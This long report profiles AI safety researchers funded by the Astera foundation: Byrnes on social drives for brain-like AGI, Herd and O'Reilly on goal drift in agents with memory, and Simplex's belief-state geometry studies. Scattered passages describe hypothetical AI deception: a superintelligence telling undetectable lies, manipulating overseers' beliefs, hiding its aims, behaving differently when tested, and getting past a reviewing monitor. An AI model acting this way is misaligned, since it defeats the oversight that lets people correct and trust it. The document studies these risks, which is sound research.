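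The other plan is to write something like human social instincts into the reward function and let the AGI develop its desires from them. Byrnes argues for it on the grounds that at least a few people turn out wise and kind. He does not want to copy all of human nature, since an AGI does not need bloodlust or teenage angst. In 2025 he realised that the two plans are more like points on a spectrum than opposites, and he distrusts all the plans along it.

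To build social instincts into brain-like AGI, engineers would first need to know how the brain produces them. The cortex learns concepts during life, and inborn circuits must somehow respond to the right ones without being able to interpret them. The abstract of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), a paper that gives Byrnes's affiliation as Astera, calls this a "symbol grounding problem". For example, people feel for a friend who cannot pay a mortgage, although the hypothalamus has no concept of a mortgage.

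Byrnes's proposed solution starts with crude inborn detectors for stimuli such as faces and voices. Their signals train other circuits, in the amygdala and elsewhere, to recognise when a person is interacting with someone else, and eventually when he is only thinking about them. If he thinks of a friend in pain, his brain briefly produces a faint version of the pain. The steering subsystem detects this and can issue a penalty, which makes helping the friend attractive. Byrnes argues that each ingredient corresponds to known anatomy, but this correspondence is weaker evidence than an experiment showing that the brain combines them this way.

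*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of reward that would be useful in an AGI. "Sympathy Reward" is the reward a person gets from thinking that a friend feels good, with a matching penalty when the friend feels bad. "Approval Reward" works the same way when the friend is thinking about that person. It makes people want their friends to like and admire them, and it eventually produces pride, a self-image and respect for norms. Both rewards reverse with enemies, so that people enjoy an enemy's suffering and like picking fights. Byrnes would leave these hostile versions out of an AGI if he could.

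An AGI with only Sympathy Reward would want people to feel as much pleasure as possible, so it might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin. Approval Reward is meant to prevent this by making the AGI care about other people's preferences and about what kind of agent it is. Byrnes had argued in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), the thirteenth post of his original series, that the wish to be liked must have its own inborn circuit, partly because evolution had good reason to build one, since people tend to defer to those they admire.

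Getting either reward to apply to the right creatures is difficult. An AGI that failed to recognise people as deserving sympathy would care about them as little as most people care about bacteria, while one that extended sympathy too widely might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. People's sense of whom to care about can change. Someone may think of bees as little machines until his friends start caring about them, and people find ways not to sympathise when sympathy would be unpleasant.

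In late 2025 Byrnes's biggest worry was that social instincts may only work properly in an agent that runs at human speed, in a human society, among others of roughly equal power. He debates this in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* through a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist observes that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed, but a superintelligence could devise lies that nobody could catch. If it craved admiration, it might alter people's brains so that they could admire it more.

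The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to Jesus, or to a cartoon character, whom they cannot manipulate. Byrnes minds lying even when the other person would hardly care, so his real motive seems to be pride in his honesty. The optimist also argues that Lee Kuan Yew stayed fairly sane and humble despite holding great power in Singapore for 30 years. But Lee still had to deal with colleagues, voters and other governments, so his example is weak evidence about an agent that nobody could restrain. Byrnes concludes that some virtues could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if designers set up the motives correctly.

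Byrnes has tried to work out how an AGI could come to take pride in the right things. For example, a person might become a proud wine connoisseur because people they admire love wine. Or they might love the taste first, then come to admire other enthusiasts and want to be like them. Byrnes prefers the second route for an AGI, because a system that sought particular people's approval would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest. He suggests giving it a strong dislike of confusion, which could grow into pride in finding the truth and explaining it clearly.

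This leads to his current favourite proposal, a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It could read every book and website but not change anything, and would tell people how it thought they could avoid disaster from other AI systems. Byrnes admits that the idea owes something to his own temperament. He says he hates the plan and expects it to fail, but every alternative looks worse. For the plan to work, programmers must be able to build the AGI, people must be willing to go along with the plan, and the AGI must reduce the danger from everyone else's AGI within months. The plan is weakest on the last point, because people might not believe the AGI's warnings.

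One commenter proposed making AGIs risk-averse instead, so they would prefer a small guaranteed payment to a gamble on seizing power. Byrnes answered that if people checked the AGI's advice before following it, the AGI would do better by telling them what they wanted to hear. If they followed its advice without checking, it could leave, and their payments would no longer influence it. The commenter conceded that this was a flaw in the plan but thought it mattered less than Byrnes did.

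### Why he studies drives and leaves the cortex alone

Most of Byrnes's colleagues at Astera study the cortex, but he has chosen to study the drives beneath it. Understanding these drives could help people make a machine that cares about others, while research on the cortex helps them make it competent. He expects others to work out the cortical algorithm without his help and to neglect the drives.

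The separation is not perfect, because social drives respond to concepts that the cortex has learned. Any account of these drives has to explain that connection, which is also the part an engineer would most need to copy. Still, a theory of compassion is much less useful for building a powerful planner than a theory of planning would be.

Byrnes is also enthusiastic about connectomics, the mapping of every connection in a brain. He would like scanning technology to arrive before brain-like AGI because it might make whole brain emulation possible, giving people an alternative to a machine with invented motives. A complete human map might also help researchers work out how emotions and moods work, though it would need a great deal of interpretation. The drives seem a better target for mapping than the cortex. If Byrnes is right, the cortex runs one fairly uniform algorithm, which engineers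 might find without a map, while the hypothalamus contains many small circuits that each do something different. But AGI builders could use a map of the whole brain too, so whether the drives or the cortex were understood first would depend on which people chose to study.

Byrnes wants to use personality research in his next project. He thinks people differ partly because the same inborn drives vary in strength, so the differences between people may show what each drive does. This approach would cost much less than mapping the brain, but it is less direct, because upbringing and circumstance also shape personality and questionnaires cannot identify brain circuits. *Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) adds that understanding the social drives could help explain mental health and morality.

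### The empty slot in the source code

Byrnes expects the builders of a future AGI to find a slot in their source code labelled "reward function" and not know what to put there. He hopes that once trial and error starts to become dangerous, they will search the literature for something better. Through his blog posts, he is trying to make sure that they find clear explanations and workable ideas.

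This works only if the builders notice the danger in time, and Byrnes's own theory suggests they may not. An AGI capable enough to make trial and error fail would also have reason to hide its aims, so the builders might see nothing wrong when they most needed to start reading. His best hope is that a weaker system frightens them, or that they take the problem seriously before anything goes wrong.

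Byrnes thinks most people working towards brain-like AGI either dismiss the idea that it could cause human extinction or believe that plans he considers inadequate will easily prevent it. In the future he imagines, he would count himself lucky if they consulted him or his writings at all. He wrote a critique of Yann LeCun's proposed AI architecture and says LeCun never responded.

Obelisk offers an early test, since its builders and Byrnes have the same funder. Its research agenda leaves out motives. Byrnes's review of 2025 divides his work that year into eight areas, including neuroscience, economics and outreach, and mentions no joint project with the laboratory. The only Astera colleague he thanks for comments is Seth Herd, another safety researcher, who found a mistake in an early draft of the social drives posts that led Byrnes to rethink and rewrite them completely. Hosting both men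 clearly improved the safety research, but there is no sign that it changed the system Obelisk is building.

Private conversations might have influenced the engineers without leaving a public trace. Byrnes expects builders to look for help only when their usual methods stop working, so the engineers' lack of interest today is consistent with his theory. But sharing an employer with him has not been enough to make them look sooner.

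His ideas have spread further among people interested in the brain. Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* calls his two-subsystem account a "remarkable synthesis" of the research. Its author had proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specific cost functions into the brain. Some readers have printed out Byrnes's introductory series, and others wanted to cite it but could not put blog posts in a bibliography, so he released it as a 200-page PDF in 2025. He hopes future builders of brain-like AGI will find this kind of literature, though it does not yet contain a reward function they could use.

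Byrnes also disagrees with his host about whether the project should exist. McCaleb hopes that biological principles will help with alignment, but Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to be ruthless unless somebody invents a way to prevent it. He studies brain-like AGI because others may build it, not because he recommends building it. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he says he is glad that Astera employs a few people to work on safety, but that not all of his colleagues trying to build the AGI share his view of the extinction risk.

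In the same essay he begs readers not to found a brain-like AGI project believing they would be more careful than everyone else. He says that many existing projects, including OpenAI and Astera, began that way, and that as far as he can tell the growing number of projects has "only made the situation worse". He makes an exception if researchers already have an excellent alignment plan and only need someone careful to carry it out, but he thinks that situation is very far off. His freedom to criticize Astera in public suggests that it has kept its promise of autonomy.

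### Replies to the "Foom & Doom" posts

*Foom & Doom 1* revives a scenario in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using little computing power. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagrees with much of this. He expects developers to have a weaker version of any new kind of AI before the full one, and to build it partly out of language models. He also thinks many current safety methods would carry over, including interpretability, training on human feedback, and controls that limit what an untrusted AI can do.

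Byrnes is baffled that Greenblatt sees a continuous path between language models and game-playing agents such as MuZero, which Byrnes considers wildly different from the point of view of alignment. Greenblatt answered that a gradual transition can still connect very different things. Even if Greenblatt is right that useful warnings will come from weak versions of brain-like AGI, those versions may not last long enough for people to act on the warnings. In the scenario Byrnes plans for, other groups catch up with the first brain-like AGI within a year or two at most, and possibly within months.

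Another reader proposed adding reinforcement learning and memory to language models step by step, so that researchers could test safety methods on systems with most of the dangerous components. The reader thought the last step would still be frightening, because the methods might fail once all the components were combined. Byrnes's own approach offers no such systems to experiment on, but he has little enthusiasm for the proposal. He expects these systems either to fall short of AGI or to lose the imitation that now keeps language models fairly safe.

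Some readers thought Byrnes was too hopeful. He is less pessimistic than Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Yudkowsky often compares AI training to evolution, which produced human drives that then shaped human desires. Byrnes points out that AGI programmers could write the drives themselves, removing one of the two steps at which things can go wrong. He also thinks an AGI could care about how it acts as well as how the world turns out, as people do.

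Jeremy Gillen, another alignment researcher, doubted that such scruples would last. An AGI that wants more people to live has a reason to build successors that want the same, but one that only objects to committing murder itself might build a successor without that objection. He compared this to someone who is disgusted by insects but happy to have somebody else pick them up. Byrnes replied that a good friend would feel responsible if they built a robot that killed you, though he was unsure whether that sense of responsibility would hold up against every loophole.

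Greenblatt took Byrnes's side on this. He argued that an agent with real integrity would not look for loopholes, and that if people asked it to build a successor with the same integrity, it would either try or say that it wouldn't. Gillen accepted that such an agent could be stable but said nobody knows how to build one whose integrity would survive large gains in intelligence and new options. Byrnes's plan depends on solving that problem, since he wants an AGI to stay honest out of pride even after it becomes powerful enough to change itself.

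## Alignment research by people who modelled the brain: O'Reilly, Herd and colleagues

Byrnes came to neuroscience from physics and works mostly from other people's experiments. Randall O'Reilly, another Astera Fellow, and Seth Herd built computer models of the brain for years before they wrote about AI safety. Herd spent 23 years in O'Reilly's laboratory. They began their safety work at a university, and Astera now supports them both. Herd no longer thinks the approach they proposed at the university is enough.

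### Networks built to explain thought

O'Reilly took his doctorate under James McClelland, a founder of connectionism, which tries to explain thought with networks of simple units resembling neurons. According to UC Davis' *Randall O'Reilly*, his group studies how three brain systems contribute to learning, memory, attention and controlled thinking: the hippocampus, the back of the neocortex, and the prefrontal cortex together with the basal ganglia. He is a primary author of Emergent, software for building and running connectionist networks. Astera lists the US Office of Naval Research, the National Institutes of Health and the defence research agency DARPA among his past funders.

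The group would read everything it could find about a mental ability, from the chemistry of single neurons to recordings of people thinking aloud. It then built a small neural network whose structure and learning rules expressed a theory of how the ability works, and tested the theory's predictions in experiments. Nobody expected the network to do anything useful. Herd, who preferred reading to programming, compares his own models to animated diagrams.

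Two of the laboratory's themes, memory and the control of thought, matter for Herd's later work. The work on memory covers, in particular, how the hippocampus replays important experiences so that the cortex can absorb them slowly. On the control of thought, Herd's models treat choosing what to think next as a small decision, made by circuits that roughly copy the ones for choosing movements.

O'Reilly moved from Boulder, Colorado, to Davis in 2019. According to Wikiwand's *Randall C. O'Reilly*, he works full time at Astera, which would fit with UC Davis now listing him as an adjunct professor. Zheng, an AI research scientist at Astera, also trained in O'Reilly's field, earning a doctorate at Davis with an emphasis on computational cognitive neuroscience.

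### The case for reasoning about a machine as if it were a person

Jilk, Herd and colleagues (2017) argued in *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* that "neuromorphic" AGI is an exception to the warning against anthropomorphism that AI safety writers often give, which is that a machine need not want or fear anything a person would. Engineers would make neuromorphic AGI by imitating the essential computations of human thought. If its drives work as human drives do, what psychologists know about people is evidence about the machine. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), developers could use this knowledge to anticipate dangers and plan the machine's training.

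An obvious objection is that nobody could prove anything about a system as untidy as a brain-like AGI. O'Reilly, the psychologist Stephen Read and their two co-authors replied that nobody is likely to prove much about any other kind of AGI either, because the real world is too unpredictable.

Their most original suggestion is that a neuromorphic AGI may need social drives, such as the wish for company, to develop its mental abilities at all, and that the same drives could make it friendly to people. If they are right, a developer who cared only about capability would still have to make the machine sociable, so safety would require no extra work. This would also count against the orthogonality thesis, the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

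Language models have weakened this suggestion, since they became fluent and knowledgeable without anyone giving them a desire for company. But they learned by imitating text written by humans, who do have that desire. A machine that had to learn from its own experience might still need a reason to pay attention to people.

*Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* proposes three safeguards:

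- drives towards caregiving, affiliation and cooperation;
- rewards that fade once the machine has had enough, as food does for someone who has eaten, so that it would not turn the world into paperclips;
- an upbringing among varied, well-meaning people who set a good moral example.

The fading rewards are the easiest of these to program, but they would help less than they seem to. People still protect their food supply after they have eaten, and a machine with modest goals could likewise go to great lengths to prevent anyone from ever interfering with those goals.

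The 2018 literature review mentions a more general doubt, that an exact copy of a human brain would keep whatever restrains the original, while a machine that only borrows from the brain might lose it. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) adds that people may be unable to reason about even a faithful simulation if it runs much faster than they do. Both points suggest that human psychology is a good guide only to a machine very similar to a human, and the engineers would be choosing which similarities to keep.

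### A small grant and an awkward trade-off

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, recommended a $98,400 grant for Herd's project at the University of Colorado (Kumar 2016, *AI Researcher Seth Herd*). The grant probably paid for some of the thinking behind the 2017 paper. The institute's *AI Safety Research* describes discussions between Herd and David Jilk, the paper's lead author, about the risks of brain-style AI, and their plan to publish the resulting theories, though it does not mention the paper.

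Herd had also promised to put a model of the brain's motivational system into a very simple environment and test whether its motives stayed stable as it learned. The first year was spent on theory while the model matured. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, a 2018 book chapter by Herd, Read and colleagues, addressed the same question through argument alone.

In people, whatever reliably predicts a reward tends to become rewarding in itself. This is how people come to want money, and how they can end up collecting stamps instead of helping hungry neighbours. The chapter calls such changes "motivation drift". Programmers could prevent it by writing fixed goals into the code, but the agent's understanding of those goals would still change as it learned. An agent built to make diamonds might reinterpret "diamond" once it learned about quarks. This "representation drift" is worse for a goal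 like human happiness, which nobody can define in the first place.

People's motives are loose, which lets their values wander but also gives them some protection against representation drift. A value can last after the original reason for it is gone. For example, a Christian who loses his faith often goes on helping the poor because helping has become worthwhile to him in its own right.

It also leaves an agent open to tampering with itself. Suppose someone offers you an implant that provides permanent ecstasy and still lets you attend to your bodily needs. You would accept if you chose whatever brings the most future reward, but refuse if you judged the future by your current goals, because with the implant you would stop pursuing them. An AGI could be made to judge by its current goals, but it would have to predict the consequences of each option in detail, and doing this for every thought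 might take far too much computing. Herd and colleagues suggested a compromise in which quick, learned impressions select the agent's thoughts and full predictions select its actions. Even then, an agent that valued rabbits might choose simulated rabbits over real ones because they were less trouble.

They ended with a dilemma between human-like motives, which reduce representation drift but allow motivation drift and tampering, and fixed goals, which reduce motivation drift and tampering but allow representation drift. Earlier, they had argued in favour of the human-like design that most people with nearly unlimited power would probably make others much better off. Herd later rejected this argument.

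### Why Herd changed his mind

Herd joined O'Reilly's laboratory as a doctoral student in 1999 and left in 2022. Between 2011 and 2014 he also studied the brain basis of cognitive bias for IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. He had worried about AGI since about 2004, and kept one theory of thought unpublished for that reason. Herd now works full time on alignment and describes himself as a research fellow at Astera, although the foundation's page does not list him among its current Fellows.

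He says the 2017 paper was more the product of a collaboration than his own work, and that it no longer reflects his beliefs. He thinks its approach is inadequate even for a fairly human-like AGI, for two reasons. First, such an AGI probably won't have human social instincts, because they are hard to reverse-engineer; he points to Byrnes's "extensive and lonely attempt". Second, even if it did have them, people with those instincts behave well only within a particular kind of society, which an AGI would not share.

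Herd supports the second reason with the history of slavery and genocide. He doesn't think psychopaths or false beliefs can explain these on their own. Ordinary people with normal social instincts also took part, some because they had convinced themselves that the victims deserved it, others because they feared for their families if they objected. Copying human instincts into a machine is not much of a safeguard if those instincts allow people to treat each other this way.

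The first reason concerns how much work remains, so Byrnes could in principle remove it by finishing that work, but the second would still apply. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes reasons that if people are able to bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AGIs probably are too, and if people can't, the situation is hopeless anyway. But people who manage it do so together, with others able to stop them, and Byrnes himself worries about how an agent with social instincts would behave if nobody could restrain it. Herd sees much the same danger and has moved to a different kind of machine, while Byrnes is still looking for a version of the instincts that would be safe in such an agent.

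### Language models with memory

Herd compares current language models to people who have no memory of their experiences and little capacity to plan or control themselves. He expects developers to add lasting memory, executive function (managing plans and goals) and metacognition (noticing one's own uncertainty and mistakes). He estimates a 50 to 90 per cent chance that the first AI able to take control from humanity will be a language model with these additions. In 2023 he wrongly expected programs that wrapped a model in memory and planning software to become useful quickly, but he was right that developers would concentrate on step-by-step reasoning.

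*LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (2025) argues that there is money to be made from agents that remember, because few firms would long employ an office worker who could follow instructions but never learn anything new. The parts already existed in 2025. Software could summarise a task in progress, much like working memory, and save past events to look up later, like human memory for experiences. Developers could also train a model further on new material, which resembles learning facts and skills. People still decided what agents should remember, because the agents were too incompetent to decide for themselves.

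An agent that chooses what to remember can change its behavior without anyone changing its goals. Herd's example is an agent whose goal is to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people. If it concludes that "people" includes some animals or other AIs, and stores this as a belief, it will act very differently even though its goal is the same. This is the representation drift described in 2018, and companies are now building the kind of agent in which it could happen.

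In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025), Herd imagines an assistant that is sorting product reviews. After finishing a step, it asks itself why it was doing that, as good workers often do, and recalls that the step was part of a larger task the user had requested. The agent might then ask why it does what users request, a question its training doesn't explicitly answer. It could decide that following instructions simply is its goal, or that being harmless means forcing people to be safe.

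Herd found no experiment that tested this directly. The closest was a 2024 experiment that examined whether models move sensibly from a subgoal to the goal above it. When Herd talked with Claude Opus 4.1 himself, it raised the idea of stopping its future self from reinterpreting its goals, unprompted. This was only one conversation, but it suggests that labs could study the question with existing models.

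He returned to the subject in June 2026 with Subramani, Arike and colleagues, in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*. One post in that series, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, adds two ways an agent's goals could change. An agent that learns on the job learns from whatever the job rewards, just as people who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time. If many copies share a memory, a conclusion reached by one can also spread to all of them. Such copies would have something close to a peer group. This matters because one reply to Herd's point about genocide was that a language model has no peer group to lead it astray.

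The co-authors think this is much less dangerous if agents keep their memories as readable text and can change only to a limited extent from the version developers tested. Herd has also proposed that a separate copy of the model review an agent's plans before the agent acts. He concedes that a very intelligent model could probably get past the reviewer. He hopes that better metacognition will make AI more useful for alignment research, though he knows it would also make AI more capable.

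### Two bets with one backer

Herd and Byrnes both reason from how the brain works, but they disagree about what language models lack. Byrnes thinks they lack the cortex's learning algorithm, which added software can't supply. He guesses in *Foom & Doom 1* that once somebody finds it, one gaming graphics card could train a human-level AGI, and that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take at most 30 person-years of research. Herd spent his career studying how separate brain systems combine to produce complex thought. He sees language models as roughly equivalent to the brain's language areas, already using the same basic strategy of chaining thoughts together, and he expects companies to add the other systems because each addition is profitable.

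Neither Herd nor Byrnes is certain of his forecast. Herd finds it "pretty plausible" that a brain-like design will overtake language models, and Byrnes encourages others to prepare for the possibility that he is wrong. Herd also thinks much of Byrnes's analysis applies to language models that learn continually, so it makes sense for a foundation to support both men while nobody knows which kind of AGI will come first.

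More oddly, Herd believes language models have overtaken brain-like approaches, while Astera is paying to develop one. He would also shut down all AGI development if he could.

Herd's research is nonetheless closer to the laboratory's than Byrnes's is. Continual learning has been on Obelisk's list of problems from early on, and Herd argues that an AGI of any design will probably have memory and that its goals may shift as it learns. The people who have visibly taken up his argument work elsewhere. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* credits his memory argument and proposes defences, and his co-authors on the 2026 series came through Aether, another research group. Herd says he has to seek out conversations with other alignment researchers because he lives outside the San Francisco Bay Area and doesn't work with a large organisation.

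## Simplex: a theory of what neural networks represent

Byrnes and Herd each work largely alone, but Astera's largest safety effort is a team, Simplex. Its founders came from neuroscience and physics, and its theory draws on both fields.

Adam Shai earned his doctorate at Caltech and spent more than a decade as a neuroscientist, training rats to perform tasks and recording their brain activity. He told Mahalingam that after ChatGPT appeared, he looked into the transformer and found nothing in its design that explained what it could do. Paul Riechers is a theoretical physicist who studied the limits of prediction. According to MATS, an AI safety fellowship programme where both men are mentors, he spent five years at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. He later turned down a tenure-track post to work on AI.

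They founded Simplex in 2024. In an early funding proposal, Simplex asked for money to hire two scientists and two engineers for a year, because the founders were still its only staff. It had a seed donation from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and $30,000 in commitments through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Astera later supported Simplex as a grantee and then made it one of its own teams. Simplex already had its theory and its best-known result when it wrote the proposal, so Astera's contribution was to expand the work.

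### What an ideal predictor keeps track of

The theory comes from computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies which features of the past help predict the future. The theory starts with a hidden Markov model, a process that moves randomly among hidden states and emits a symbol at each step.

Simplex's favourite example is Mess3, a process that has three hidden states and emits the symbols A, B and C. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses a version that stays in its current state 90 per cent of the time and moves to each of the others 5 per cent of the time. Each state has a most likely symbol, which the process emits 85 per cent of the time when it arrives or stays in that state. It emits each of the other two symbols 7.5 per cent of the time.

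Someone who sees only the symbols can never be sure of the state. The best they can do is keep a probability for each state and revise all three after every symbol. This list of probabilities is called a belief state, and the rule for revising it is Bayes' theorem:

η′ = ηTₓ / sum(ηTₓ)

Here η is the old belief, written as a row of probabilities, and η′ is the new one. Tₓ is a table for x, the symbol that just appeared. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that a process in state *i* will emit x and move to state *j*. Dividing by the sum makes the new probabilities add up to one.

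Suppose the observer starts with a probability of one third on each state and sees an A. Multiplying by the table for A gives 0.283, 0.025 and 0.025. These add up to one third, the probability of seeing an A, and dividing by that sum gives a new belief of 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. If a B comes next, the same calculation gives about 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. If the B had come before the A, the first two numbers would be swapped, so the belief depends on the order of the symbols as well as their counts.

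Three probabilities that add up to one can be plotted as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Mathematicians call the triangle and its higher-dimensional relatives simplexes. The points for all the beliefs that sequences of Mess3 symbols can produce form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. The theory predicts that a network trained to predict the symbols will contain this fractal, even though it isn't visible in the strings of As, Bs and Cs.

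### Finding the fractal

Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained a small transformer, with four layers and a window of ten symbols, to predict the next symbol of Mess3 without giving it the hidden states. After each sequence, the network's last layer holds 64 numbers, its activations. They calculated the ideal belief for every possible sequence, then used linear regression to look for a plane in the 64-dimensional space where the activations matched those beliefs. They found one, and the points in it reproduced the fractal with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

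A regression with 64 inputs can produce a pattern by chance, so they checked the result. The fractal emerged gradually during training, so it did not come from the network's design. A regression fitted to 20 per cent of the data worked nearly as well on the other 80 per cent. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each sequence was paired with the wrong one, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.

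Another experiment tested whether the network represented more than its prediction of the next symbol. The training data came from a process that emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two differ. The process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next symbol but different odds for later ones. Distances between the network's internal representations closely matched distances between belief states, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit. They matched distances between next-symbol predictions much less closely, with an R² of 0.31. Training only on next-symbol prediction had led the network to keep information useful for predicting later symbols.

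This second geometry, however, appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all the layers, so a safety tool that inspected one layer would have missed it. A network also might not store its beliefs in a form that linear regression can find. At a hackathon that Simplex co-hosted, a participant set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solved the same task perfectly without storing its beliefs that way. Ordinary training usually seems to produce the readable form, but nobody has proved that it always will.

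### Later experiments on small networks

An ideal observer updates its belief one symbol at a time, while a transformer processes its whole window at once. The transformer's attention heads, which carry information from earlier symbols to later ones, can only add up a separate contribution from each symbol. To explain how the network works within this limit, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, rewrote the update as a starting belief plus one correction for each symbol seen. In Mess3, the correction is multiplied by 1 − 3*x* with each step back, where *x* is the chance of moving to each of the other states. If *x* is 0.15, each symbol counts 0.55 times as much as the one after it.

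The attention in trained networks followed this curve. Just after the attention step, the activations formed a different fractal, the one the rewritten formula predicts, and the next part of the network transformed it into the correct shape. The theory also predicted that a single attention head would fail when *x* is more than one third. The factor is then negative, so the corrections have to alternate in sign, but attention weights cannot be negative. A network with one head did perform worse, and adding a second head fixed the problem. The match was poorer for processes whose symbols reveal more about the hidden state. Still, interpretability researchers usually discover a network's mechanism only after examining the trained network, and here the theory described much of it in advance.

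In *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) studied processes that no finite set of hidden states can generate. One, Bloch Walk, needs only a single quantum bit of memory. Another, Moon, needs a description more general than quantum theory, but one with only three dimensions. The networks were ordinary, non-quantum software, yet their activations followed these compact descriptions. Similarities between belief states in the networks matched the descriptions with an R² of at least 0.99, compared with 0.36 to 0.56 for a conventional approximation. This held for both transformers and LSTMs, an older design. Tools that assume a network's concepts are separate and mutually exclusive may therefore be designed to find the wrong shapes.

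Real text depends on many hidden factors at once, and the number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five hidden processes and merged their outputs into a single stream with 432 possible tokens. Nothing in the tokens indicated that there were five processes. A network that tracked every combination would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while one that tracked each process separately would need 10. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the activations. Larger networks, which had room for all 242 dimensions, gave similar results.

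The team then replaced some tokens with random ones. This links an observer's beliefs about the five processes, so tracking them separately loses information. The networks' representations still shrank to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. When the noise was heavy, they later expanded to recover the lost information. If large models have the same tendency, researchers could study or alter one part of a model's representation of the world without understanding the rest. Even in this experiment, though, the parts were only approximately separate, and the researchers had designed the five processes and knew what to look for.

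A network trained on several sources must also infer which one produced its input. In its 2025 progress report, Simplex describes training networks on tosses from 29 coins with different biases. Given tosses of the fair coin, a network's predictions at first get worse, because a few early heads suggest a biased coin, and then recover as more tosses come in. The more coins there were in training, the slower the recovery. Simplex suggests that language models treat the personas in their training text in much the same way, so that the tone of a prompt shifts a model towards the kind of person who writes like that.

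### Do large language models do the same?

The small networks were trained only on artificial symbols, and a large language model might work quite differently. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee et al., 2026) tested six open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on 40 hidden Markov models. Thirty of these were new, so the language models are unlikely to have seen them in training. The researchers gave each language model 20,000 letters in a row, in the form "F Q V F Q", with no explanation. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off.

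In the last 5,000 letters, linear regression recovered the belief states with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the model and process, while shuffled beliefs scored extremely low. The high scores somewhat overstate the support for the theory, because activations from much simpler sequences also scored surprisingly well for most processes. The better evidence is that the real sequences usually scored higher than the simpler ones, by an amount that roughly followed the theory's predictions.

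Balcells and colleagues also tested whether the models use these representations, which the 2024 experiment had left open. They replaced the belief in a model's activations at the last ten positions with a different one. The model's next prediction moved towards the one the inserted belief implied, while inserting a random belief had no such effect. They could not establish whether the models also use the information about symbols further ahead.

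The models represented more information than they used in their predictions. The largest Qwen model typically predicted only about as well as a simple program that uses only the last three to five letters, although for most processes its activations contained enough information to do better. This supports looking inside a model, because judging this one by its answers alone would have underestimated the information it represented.

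The processes were still artificial, and the team had selected ones that the models could predict well. Results for the smallest Gemma model were weaker. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) addresses the artificiality by hiding a variable with eight possible values in text that reads more like ordinary language. The model tracked the probabilities of those values as the theory predicts, but an experimenter had still planted the variable and knew the right answer.

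### From toy processes to safety tools

Simplex states on its website that "understanding intelligence is safety". Riechers gives the example of AI systems that explain themselves plausibly but not truthfully. A model may keep a running estimate of whether a conversation is a test, which is a hidden fact about the world, much like the state of Mess3. If engineers could read that estimate, they would know when to distrust the model's good behavior.

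To build such a monitor, they would have to find the estimate without knowing its location or shape in advance. In the experiments on known processes, the researchers can calculate every belief and then search for it, but nobody can write down the hidden process behind ordinary text. The full set of beliefs about that process would also need more dimensions than any network has, so a language model must compress them, and the theory does not yet specify what the model discards.

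*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes an attempt to find these geometries without knowing them in advance. The search used sparse autoencoders, a common tool that breaks activations into many features, few of which are active at once. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, it found 13 promising clusters of features. Five passed a statistical test that no control cluster passed, and only one of those also had the expected effect when the researcher altered the activations. The main obstacle is the lack of ordinary text with known hidden variables to check such findings against. Astera says Simplex is now building its own tools for this kind of search and applying its theory to frontier systems.

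A more modest, nearer-term use of the theory is testing interpretability methods. Simplex can train a small network whose internal geometry it knows, then check whether a popular method finds that geometry. It proposed testing sparse autoencoders this way in its first funding bid, and MATS's *Paul Riechers, Adam Shai* still lists the idea among possible projects for fellows. Such tests would be useful even if the theory never extended to frontier models, because researchers would have little reason to trust a tool on an unfamiliar network if it failed on one whose structure they knew.

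The founders gave reasons the approach might fail. Computational mechanics mostly describes perfect predictors, which real AI systems are not. Much of what matters may also depend on the details of a particular architecture, which a general theory of prediction would miss. The work on attention and the tests on large models have addressed some of these concerns, but only for processes far simpler than language.

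A reader of the 2025 progress report raised a different worry, that research this basic might advance AI's capabilities more than its safety. The worry has some merit, because in 2024 Shai and colleagues expected the theory to show how many dimensions a network needs to predict as well as possible, and how well it could predict with fewer. Those answers would interest anyone designing a cheaper model. But Simplex mostly describes what ordinary training already produces, and developers get the benefits of that training without reading Simplex's papers.

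The worry is more serious inside Astera because a theory of how a network should arrange and update its beliefs about hidden variables could help the AGI team get its layered world models to work, as well as help Simplex inspect them.

So far, Simplex's experiments have also covered only prediction, while Astera's agents will learn from reward and choose actions. MATS lists interpretability of reinforcement learning models as another possible project.

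### Transformers first, brains later

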